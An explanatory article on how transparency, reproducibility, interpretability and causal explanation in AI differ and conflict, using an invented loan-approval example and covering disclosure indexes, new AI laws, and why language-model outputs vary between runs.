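# Transparency, Reproducibility, Interpretability and Causality in AI: Four Demands and the Conflicts Between Them

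## What are the four demands, and how do they differ?

Regulators, scientists and the public ask for transparency, reproducibility, interpretability and causal explanation when deciding whether to trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A system is transparent to the extent that people can get information about it, reproducible if they can obtain its results again, and interpretable if a person can understand how it works. An explanation of its output is causal if it names something that made a difference to that output. These properties are separate, though much writing on AI treats them as one. A system can have one and lack another, and improving one sometimes damages another.

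### Trained models and the black-box problem

Most current AI systems rely on a trained model, a program whose behavior comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. The usual kind is a neural network, made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes on a result. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one affects the other. The weights start out more or less random. A training program then runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this with many examples, billions or trillions for the largest models, and produces a very long list of numbers.

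Nobody chooses a modern neural network's weights one by one, and nobody can tell what a single weight is for by looking at it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow. By contrast, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described the first artificial neural networks in the 1940s, set every connection by hand so that the network computed a logical function, and anyone who knew the plan could read the weights. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes how large networks that learn their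 own weights gained performance but lost that readability.

A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs a person can see but whose workings they cannot follow. The same model can be clear to its developer and a black box to everyone else. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) distinguishes the developer who cannot trace the computation, the domain expert who cannot make scientific sense of it, and the ordinary user who has no everyday understanding of it.

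### One lender, two models

Take a lender that decides on small personal loans. Its older model consists of three rules. The lender refuses anyone who

1. has made two or more late payments in the past twelve months,
2. owes more than half of the total credit limit on their cards, or
3. has held their credit accounts for less than two years on average.

Everyone else gets the loan. The alternative model is a neural network that takes 200 inputs from the application and the credit file and estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The lender approves anyone whose estimate is above 90 percent. The network has two inner layers of 200 and 50 units and a single output, which gives it about 50,000 weights, a tiny number by current standards.

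The lender is invented, but its rules resemble real practice. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, and that the company gave interpretability as a reason for this choice. The factors include the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

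An applicant this lender has rejected can reasonably ask four things: what they may see, whether they would get the same answer again, whether they can follow the reasoning, and what would change the outcome.

The question "What may I see?" is about *transparency*, the availability of relevant information about a system (its data, code, weights, tests and use) to a given audience for a given purpose. The lender could print the three rules in its refusal letters, or show them only to a regulator. For the network, it could publish the weights, describe the customer records used for training, or release error rates from its tests. The definition includes the audience and purpose because a refused applicant would learn little from 50,000 weights, and a bank examiner would need more than a leaflet. The vocabulary collected in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*,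 a working page of the committee that writes international AI standards, similarly defines a transparent system as one about which the relevant stakeholders get appropriate information. ISO's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) sorts this information by the objectives of different stakeholders.

*Reproducibility* means that a result can be obtained again, by rerunning the system, retraining it, or repeating the study on new data. The applicant can rerun the system by submitting the same form tomorrow. The lender's engineers can retrain the network on the same records, from different random starting weights, and check whether the same people get loans. Another lender can repeat the study by trying the method on its own customers. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. Adkins, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2022), in *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to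 Machine-Learning Transparency*, point out that releasing the source code does not by itself make a model's results reproducible, because of the nature of learning algorithms and the way people train them.

*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can apply the three rules to their own file by hand. They could also work through the network by hand, but after about 50,000 multiplications they would have the correct score without understanding why the network produced it. Lipton distinguishes several levels of understanding, from grasping a whole model at once to making sense of its parts. When a model is hard to understand, the lender can add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterward, usually as an approximation. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the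 model computed.

Interpretability depends on the reader, but it can still be measured. An experimenter can show people a model and count how often they predict its next output correctly, though the count will differ between groups of people. Rozario and Čevora (2023) therefore go too far when they argue, in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, an article from a consultancy, that of transparency, interpretability and explainability, only transparency can be measured objectively.

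A *causal explanation* describes what would happen if someone changed something in the model or in the world. Suppose the applicant owes $6,000 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000. That is 60 percent, so the lender refuses under rule 2. If the card company raised the limit to $12,500, the same debt would be 48 percent of the limit and the lender would approve. The credit limit is therefore a cause of the decision, but it is not a cause of repayment, because raising it leaves the applicant's income and debts unchanged. Lipton describes people doing this with real credit scores: they request higher credit lines, spend as before, and improve their debt ratio without becoming any better able to pay. The lender's decision and the repayment of the loan therefore have different causal explanations.

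A readable model does not protect against mistaking an association for a cause. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) stress that models trained on natural data, including regressions that anyone can read, pick up associations produced by outside factors. An analyst can treat such an association as causal only after accounting for all of those factors, which rarely happens.

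### Meeting one demand without another

The lender can satisfy any of the four demands and still fail another. The table gives one case for each of eight combinations.

| Met | Not met | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Interpretability | The lender publishes every weight of its network, and no applicant or loan officer can make sense of them. |
| Interpretability | Transparency | Loan officers can apply the three rules in their heads, but the lender keeps the rules secret from applicants. |
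| Transparency | Reproducibility | The lender publishes its training code without the random starting weights, and a second training run refuses different people. |
| Reproducibility | Transparency | An applicant submits the same form ten times, gets ten identical refusals and learns nothing about the model. |
| Interpretability | Reproducibility | The lender refits its three cut-offs to new data every month. Each version is easy to read, and the same application passes in March and fails in April. |
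| Reproducibility | Causal explanation | The network always favors applicants who live at number 7, because such people happened to repay in the training years. |
| Interpretability | Causal explanation | Rule 2 is plain to read, yet a higher credit limit changes the decision and leaves the chance of repayment alone. |
| Causal explanation | Interpretability | Tests show that a higher credit limit would reverse one of the network's refusals, while the rest of the computation stays obscure. |

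Two rows need a qualification, because repeating a study on new data is a partial check on causality. The preference for number 7 will reappear in a rerun, and probably after retraining on the same records, but another lender with other customers would be unlikely to find it. The check is only partial because an association produced by a stable common cause will also appear in the new data.

The other is the row about published weights, because whether such weights must stay unreadable is now an experimental question. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a report in which Takehi and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network plays from its weights, and could repair a failing control network by editing 3.5 percent of its weights. The paper then tests the reading claim with a different model. The experimenters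 gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image-type networks as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the networks, and asked what data each had learned from. By its own account, the model read the edges of a network closely and only sampled the middle, and several of its claims failed when the experimenters checked them against the weights. This does not refute Takehi and colleagues. But the networks were small, and a machine that could read the weights of a large one would still have to explain them to a person before the lender's applicants were any better off.

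### The same words with other meanings

Other authors define these terms differently, so a reader has to translate between them. Lipton made interpretability the larger category, with two parts: transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model. Under his definition, publishing all 50,000 weights would not make the lender's network transparent at all. Mei and colleagues, including Lipton, document the opposite arrangement, in which transparency is the larger category. They collected seven definitions of transparency from different fields. Reproducibility and interpretability are two of the seven, alongside meanings from public policy, data handling and fairness research. They call transparency a suitcase word because different speakers use it to mean different things.

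The opposite arrangement is common. Adkins and colleagues present reproducibility, interpretability and documentation as ways to achieve transparency. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalog for assessing AI products, lists explainability, interpretability, traceability and reproducibility under transparency. Afroogh and colleagues call a model "transparent" when its inner logic is both fully visible and comprehensible, which removes the distinction made in the first row of the table.

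"Explainability" is also used inconsistently. In much technical writing, it refers to post-hoc methods that approximate a model from outside, while "interpretable" describes a model that people can understand directly. In *Trust in AI* (2024), explainability is instead the deeper of the two, since interpretability covers the relation between input and output and explainability extends to the inner workings. An outside approximation therefore counts as explainability only under the first usage.

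In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three properties by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user. The scheme leaves out reproducibility and causation. NIST's "why" requires only an explanation of what the decision means in context, so the lender could meet it by writing "your card balances are high for a borrower of your kind" without saying whether lower balances would have reversed the refusal.

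The standards bodies also disagree about which question each term answers. The ISO/IEC vocabulary assigns "Why?" to explainability, whereas an ISO/IEC report on software testing ties explainability to how a system reached a given result, and interpretability to how the underlying technology works. In a draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) linked transparency to whether the output suffices to judge compliance, explainability to whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability to whether the output supports a meaningful decision. The wording in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) may change again, since the framework is under revision. The changes that the White House requested in July 2025 include removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but not redefining these terms.

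People who write about using AI often don't make these distinctions. For *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) searched three databases, screened 156 records and analyzed 33 papers, with two team members reading each. Twenty-nine of the 33 raised transparency, explainability, interpretability or "explicability". Those papers did not clearly distinguish the terms and used them all for one concern: whether clinicians and patients can understand well enough how decisions are made. The review covers a small field, and it counted whether a paper raised a theme, not how carefully the paper treated it. Many of the 33 were broad overviews that mentioned ethics only in passing. The finding is about the medical literature and would be weak evidence about computer science on its own, but Afroogh and colleagues complain that researchers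 who specialize in explaining AI also use the terms interchangeably.

Loose wording causes practical problems. Mei and colleagues write that policymakers make vague demands, and engineers devise solutions that may not address the concern behind them. For example, a lender ordered to be "transparent" can publish its model's weights in good faith, yet its applicants may still not know what they would have to change to get a loan.

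### Trust, reliance, acceptance and trustworthiness

People usually make the four demands for the sake of trust, a term that also needs to be separated into distinct concepts. *Trust* is confidence in a system, *reliance* is acting on its output, and *acceptance* is willingness to have it used. *Trustworthiness* means deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it.

A loan officer relies on the network without trusting it if she doubts it but follows its scores because her employer insists. Lim and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a patient in an emergency, perhaps barely conscious, may have to "trust" whatever tools the crew uses because there is no alternative. An applicant can trust the network without accepting it if he is confident that it predicts repayment well but objects to a machine deciding who gets credit. A lender can also use a good brochure to win trust for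 a network that nobody has tested. Afroogh and colleagues also separate trust from reliance, but they reserve "reliance" for dependence based on consistent performance and on outputs that someone can verify. The wider definition describes people's behavior better, since they often act on outputs that nobody has verified.

Trustworthiness is the hardest of the four to define. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 describes it as the ability to verifiably meet stakeholders' expectations. This definition usefully requires proof, but expectations can be low or mistaken, so a system that meets them may still not deserve much confidence.

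Lipton asked what trust would have to mean to justify demanding interpretability. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted without being understood. But someone who hands over control to a model may care about which cases it gets wrong as well as how many. If a lending model's errors fall on applicants whom any loan officer would have judged correctly, the lender has reason to keep the loan officer, even if the model's average accuracy is high.

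Lim and colleagues found that 19 of the 33 emergency-care papers discuss trust, but few define it. Some also conflate trust in an AI system with trust in the hospital that uses it. Philosophers disagree over whether a machine can be trustworthy. Some hold that trust is a relation between persons, so the word does not properly apply to machines, while others hold that a system is trustworthy if it reliably does its job. The definitions above allow trust in a machine, because one can have confidence in a system without having confidence in a person.

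### What "paradox" means here

Writers on AI use the word "paradox" loosely. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists at least seven paradoxes. One of them, the "paradox of scale", is the wish for systems that can handle ever more data, which involves no obvious contradiction. In discussions of the four demands, the word refers to three quite different situations.

Sometimes a conflict is a logical incompatibility, where no possible system could satisfy both requirements. For example, under Afroogh and colleagues' definitions, a second model that was completely faithful to a black box would make the original interpretable, so no black box can have a completely faithful explanation. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on those definitions. It doesn't rule out a partial explanation that is accurate in what it covers, which may be all a refused applicant needs.

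More often the word refers to a practical trade-off, in which more of one good thing means less of another. Unlike a contradiction, a trade-off can shrink when someone finds a better method. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* uses "transparency paradox" to mean that openness about a system can make it easier to hack or misuse, and then raises the question of how to balance security against transparency. NIST mentions similar tensions between interpretability and both privacy and predictive accuracy. It notes that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake.

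The remaining use is for a measure that defeats its own purpose. Suppose the lender publishes its three rules out of fairness. Applicants respond by asking for higher credit limits, more of them pass rule 2, and the rule stops separating those who will repay from those who will not. Lipton warns that such gaming may destroy the predictive power of real credit scores, and adds that the credit companies FICO and Experian acknowledge the manipulation and even suggest guides to improving one's rating. Explanations can backfire as well. On some of their consulting projects, Rozario and Čevora shared the output of explanation methods with clients to build trust in a model. Clients often preferred the simple explanations to the model and used them in its place, although the explanations were much less accurate. This evidence comes from a single firm, without a controlled comparison.

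## What does transparency require, and what does the law now ask for?

Whether a system is transparent depends on the audience and the purpose. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines something (X) as transparent to an audience (A) for a purpose (P) when relevant and understandable information about X is available and accessible to A, and that information is sufficient for P.

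Each of these conditions can fail by itself. Information is available only if it exists. If the lender never compared its network's error rates for younger and older applicants, nobody can obtain that comparison. Information that exists may be inaccessible because the owner refuses to release it or puts it in a footnote that no search finds. It may also be unintelligible to the people who need it, or clear but irrelevant to their question.

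Transparency requires that information be understandable, but it differs from interpretability. A loan officer can understand a table of a network's error rates without understanding how the network works. Transparency also differs from openness, which Hayes and colleagues treat as an attitude of willing disclosure. Edward Snowden's leaks made American surveillance programs more transparent, although the agency that ran them had tried to keep them secret. An organization can also be open without being transparent, if it willingly publishes thousands of pages that do not inform its audience.

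### An applicant, an auditor and a rival

Suppose the lender's network estimates an 84 percent chance that an applicant will repay, and the lender refuses him because its cut-off is 90 percent. To contest the refusal or qualify next time, he needs to know the cut-off, his score, the entries in his file that lowered it, and whether those entries are correct, all of which would fit in a letter.

An auditor who wants to know whether the network wrongly refuses some groups more often than others needs far more: thousands of past applications, the decisions, the applicants' group membership and their later repayment records. Refused applicants have no repayment records because they never had a loan to repay, so the auditor also needs to know how the lender dealt with that gap. She could do most of this work without examining the network's weights.

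A rival lender wants to offer the same scores without paying to develop the network. The weights and a description of the inputs would be nearly enough to do that. Publishing the weights would therefore help the rival most and the applicant least, although it looks like the most generous disclosure the lender could make. Under the definition, the lender does not have to serve every audience, and commercial secrecy is an understandable reason to refuse the rival.

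The X in the definition also varies. Hayes and colleagues take from Loi, Ferrario and Viganò a list of four things people may want to know about an algorithm's design. For the lender, the first is the goal, perhaps fewer defaults or higher profit. The second is how engineers turned that goal into something a computer can calculate, here a 90 percent cut-off on estimated repayment. The third is how well the network performs, including its errors for different groups. The fourth is consistency, meaning proof that the lender applies the same model to everyone, even if outsiders cannot watch it do so.

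### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works, and Hayes and colleagues use the same division. The first is secrecy. Owners withhold information to protect intellectual property or to stop people from gaming the system, and sometimes people don't know that an algorithm judged them. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code or statistics. The third is that the model can be too large and complex for even experts to understand.

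If the lender published everything it has, the secrecy would end. An applicant who cannot read code still could not understand the material, though he might find a journalist or consumer group who could. Even an expert would face a network too large to follow. People without technical expertise also need support, such as education, expert help or an explanation written for them. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) counts users' basic understanding of data and algorithms among the things that transparency depends on.

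Whether anything can remove the obstacle of scale depends partly on what opacity means. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible for them to know every relevant element of it. By that standard, large networks will probably always be opaque to people. Claus Beisbart, another philosopher, instead judges opacity by how difficult it is for an average scientist to know and understand why a result came about. Hayes and colleagues largely side with Beisbart, whose account allows opacity to come in degrees and to shrink as research tools improve. His account also fits the relational definition better, because what counts as relevant depends on the purpose. The auditor can still count the network's mistakes even if its scale prevents her from saying how it weighs an applicant's history.

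### What developers disclose

The most detailed record of disclosure by large AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other products depend on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89 percent of them. The companies could then reply.

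The table sorts their findings by the main kinds of information a developer can release.

| Information | What outsiders could do with it | What the 13 companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Look for bias, copyrighted work or leaked test questions | Five gave the size of their training data. Only IBM named its licensed sources. |
| Code | Train and run the model themselves | Only IBM released code for both. |
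| Weights | Run, modify and study the finished model | Five released them. |
| Evaluations | Check claims about ability and risk | Twelve reported tests of ability, and two gave the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four reported tests of risk on release, one of them repeatably. |
| Incidents | Learn how the model fails in use | Companies averaged 43 percent on monitoring after release, which includes incident reporting. |
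| Use | Learn who relies on the model and for what | Companies averaged 25 percent on usage data. |

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This omission weakens the entries on evaluations, because a model may score well on questions that were in its training data along with their answers.

"Open" models usually have only open weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can rerun such a model, which helps with the simplest kind of reproducibility, but without the data and training code nobody can rebuild it or trace a particular behavior to its source. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fuller openness is possible. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's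 weights, data and training code.

A developer can release its model's weights and still score low on transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26 despite open weights. Writer, an American company that sells to businesses, scored 72 with closed weights.

The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and only slightly above the first edition's 37 in 2023. That fall overstates the change in companies' behavior, because the team also changed the test. Fifty-five of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the team made several of the rest stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them the average would be about 49, so they account for nearly half of the drop.

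Some of the decline was real, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. Of those the team approached, 74 percent submitted a report in 2024 and 30 percent did in 2025. The team wrote the initial reports for six companies, so a low score may partly reflect information it failed to find. Its assessments cover the leading models of May 2025, which most of these companies have since replaced.

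Wan and colleagues suggest that companies are secretive partly because copyright lawsuits discourage them from naming their data and spending on computing power has become a competitive advantage. But IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and the team concludes from such differences in scores that a company's own choices matter more than outside pressure. IBM is an imperfect example because it said its model cost about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more has more to lose by describing how it spent the money.

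The Index covers some of the other demands, but only lightly. A few indicators concern reproducibility, such as whether outsiders could repeat a company's evaluations or replicate its data. One indicator gives credit for showing users the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. No indicator measures whether a person can follow how a model arrives at an answer, so a company could score 100 with a model that nobody understands.

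### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to replace voluntary disclosure with duties. The table gives the main ones as of December 2026.

| Law | Applies from | Who learns what | Demand it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Organizations that use a high-risk system learn its performance and limits. | Transparency, with some interpretability |
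| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mostly August 2026 | People learn that they are dealing with an AI system or with AI-made content. | Transparency |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Depends on the high-risk rules | A person affected by a decision learns its main elements. | Causal explanation, in part |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The public sees safety plans and reports, and the state receives incident reports. | Transparency |
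| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The public and the state get similar information, with faster incident reports. | Transparency |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | An independent auditor sees unredacted documents, and the public sees a summary. | Transparency |

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. The lender's network would qualify if it operated in the EU. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

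Article 13 is written for the organization that uses a system. A lender that bought its network from a supplier would receive instructions covering accuracy, limits and how to interpret the output, but the applicant would not. Article 86 entitles the applicant to ask the lender for a clear account of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A reply that his card balances counted most heavily against him might well satisfy this requirement, but it would not tell him what balance would have led to approval. Courts have not yet settled how much Article 86 requires. Since it covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before the postponed rules apply.

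The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to publish a summary of the training data, with penalties from August 2026. A summary may help a copyright holder, but it does not contain enough information to retrain a model. Wan and colleagues judge that the Act otherwise requires little public disclosure from these developers. Companies may sign a Code of Practice as a way to comply, but it only encourages them to consider publishing more of their documentation.

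The three American state laws would not apply to the lender, because they cover developers of frontier models, defined as general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An American applicant who is refused has to rely on older credit law, which requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal.

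California's law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also requires a report with each new model and gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the state sees more than the public does. Starting in 2027, the public will get a yearly anonymized summary.

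New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), later amendments aligned the act with California's law. One difference is New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, notes that the attorney general can enforce the act but private citizens have no right to sue under it.

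The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

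Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes this as a move from transparency to verification, but the verification is narrow. The auditor reports on whether the developer has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework. The developer writes that framework, including the thresholds at which a risk becomes serious, so a developer with lenient thresholds could pass. The law also does not tell the auditor to rerun the developer's evaluations, so the audit does not test reproducibility, although the law does require machine-readable summaries to make claims easier to verify.

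These laws may matter well beyond the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* considers federal legislation unlikely in the near term and argues that the states have in effect created a national standard.

### Disclosure as display

Some critics doubt that more disclosure means more knowledge. The legal scholar Ida Koivisto argues that those who disclose information also select and arrange what others see, so they can appear open and gain legitimacy while important matters stay out of view. Larsson and Heintz discuss her complaint that scholars have neglected this negative side of transparency. They trace some of the word's appeal to the everyday metaphor of knowing as seeing, which makes transparency sound good even before anyone asks what it shows.

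Their review collects related criticisms. Paul de Laat warned that organizations can create opacity through transparency, whether or not they intend to. Matthew Crain studied American data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, and concluded that transparency rules could at worst create "an illusion of reform" in that industry. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that looking inside a system is not enough for accountability, and that people should also examine the institutions and workers that give the algorithm its effects.

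California now requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model, but smaller companies' reports need to contain only seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A product page could supply all seven. Larger companies must add summaries of their risk assessments, which they may redact to protect trade secrets or security. Readers may reasonably think that a transparency report has told them more than it has.

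A report like this can mislead its readers, but even an incomplete disclosure can let outsiders catch mistakes. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Its reporters did not have the formula, but they obtained the scores of people in one Florida county and compared them with later criminal records. According to Hayes and colleagues, ProPublica found that the tool was 77 percent more likely to flag Black defendants than white defendants as at higher risk of future violent crime. The tool's maker disputed the analysis, and statisticians argued for years over which measure of fairness was right. That debate was possible because the scores and court records were available.

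Outsiders can also compare published statements. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns AI companies' published model documentation into trading cards, invites readers to compare safety evidence across models and look for gaps in the reporting. The Index team could tell that AI21 Labs had stopped reporting its energy use only because the company had once reported it. In California and Illinois, a false statement about catastrophic risk can also bring a penalty, so a prosecutor can test the commitments in a published safety plan.

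The reply to the critics is strongest where outsiders have evidence that the discloser did not choose, as ProPublica did with court records. A reader of a frontier developer's risk summary usually has no independent record of the tests behind it, and so cannot tell whether the summary is honest or flattering. Giving the public, or an auditor bound by confidentiality, access to the test results would solve this problem, but a longer summary from the developer would not.

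## What does it take to get the same result from an AI system twice?

An auditor with access to a developer's test results will want to know whether she could get the same results herself. Rerunning the model, retraining it and repeating the study on new data each keep different things fixed, so matching results show something different in each case.

| Repetition | Stays the same | Changes | What a match shows |
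|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Weights and input | Time, server load, perhaps the hardware | The model does produce the reported output. |
| Retraining | Training data and method | Random starting weights, order of the examples | The result did not depend on one lucky training run. |
| New data | Method and question | The people or test questions | The result holds beyond the original records. |

### Same text, same odds or same meaning

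Two runs of a language model on the same input will normally produce different outputs. The model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the model calculates again. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. Because the outputs differ, someone has to decide how much they can differ and still count as the same result.

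In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish three standards. Bitwise determinism requires every bit of the output to match. Distributional reproducibility lets individual answers vary but requires their frequencies to hold steady. A model that solves a problem in 80 percent of runs today must also do so next week and on other machines. Semantic stability requires only that the meaning or the practical outcome stay the same, so "We cannot offer you a loan" and "your application was unsuccessful" would count as one answer.

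A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. If a model approves the same applicant in exactly half of its runs, the distribution of its outputs is stable, but their meaning is as unstable as it could be. The applicant cares that the meaning stays the same, while an engineer tracing a fault may need identical bits.

### Why the likeliest word can change

The same prompt often gives different text even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely word, a method called greedy decoding. The text should be the same every time, because no random choice remains and the weights do not change. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the best explanation so far for the differences.

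An AI system can give different results on the same input partly because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010. A language model adds up thousands of products at each step, so a different order can change the last digits of its probabilities.

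Other people's requests change the order in which a server adds numbers. The server processes requests in batches because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, work fastest on many requests at once. In a large batch, each core of the chip can add up the numbers for its part of the work from beginning to end. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a long sum among several of them and then combines the partial totals. This groups the numbers differently, which changes how they round. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so they cannot predict which grouping their request will get.

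Usually none of this matters, because the most likely word leads by a wide margin, but it does matter when two words are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded one such case. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64, so greedy decoding chose a different word. From then on the model was continuing two different texts, which could become very different.

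The lender's network does the same kind of arithmetic but produces only one number, so rounding could change a decision only for an applicant whose estimate is almost exactly at the 90 percent cut-off. A language model, by contrast, makes hundreds or thousands of choices in a long answer, and each one affects the ones after it.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to a race among parallel cores, in which the total depends on which core finishes first, but this common explanation is probably wrong for most text generation. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time, because the usual operations do not let cores race. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this. In its tests, Nvidia chips were deterministic unless the software called a rare type of operation that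 allows a race, and a request's result could change with the size of its batch even when its own input stayed the same. A server can therefore be deterministic, always giving the same outputs for the same complete set of requests, while each user sees answers vary. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes the same batch effect in models that generate images.

### The fix and its price

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that the order of addition for each request no longer depends on the batch. To test this, it asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. With ordinary software, the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true,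 so this first difference was only in wording. With the rewritten operations, all 1,000 responses were identical.

The fix costs speed, because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. Later work has reduced the cost:

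- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for SGLang, a popular program for running language models.
- *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the ordinary operations and pads batches to a fixed shape instead. It measured how expensive the alternative can be: one rewritten operation took up to 36 times as long as the standard version.
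- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, keep many fast operations and fix only the choice among them. Their system took 4 to 17 percent longer per token than ordinary software, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long on the same large deployments.

The figure for Detent depends on tuning the system to its traffic. With settings tuned for a different kind of traffic, one model took more than four times as long. Still, the overhead has fallen enough for a major developer to accept it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-independent operations into its own training and serving software, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. Others leave the choice to the user. *Reproducibility*, a page in the manual for vLLM, another widely used serving program, says vLLM does not guarantee repeatable results by default "for the sake of performance".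 Even with the right settings, the guarantee applies only on the same hardware and software version.

Whether it is worth making a system's output repeatable depends on what would otherwise vary. Xin and colleagues gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With ordinary software, the load changed the wording of 790 answers and the final result of 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. Someone comparing models by their overall scores could ignore this variation, but it would matter to someone who had asked one of the 33 questions.

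### Other machines and other number formats

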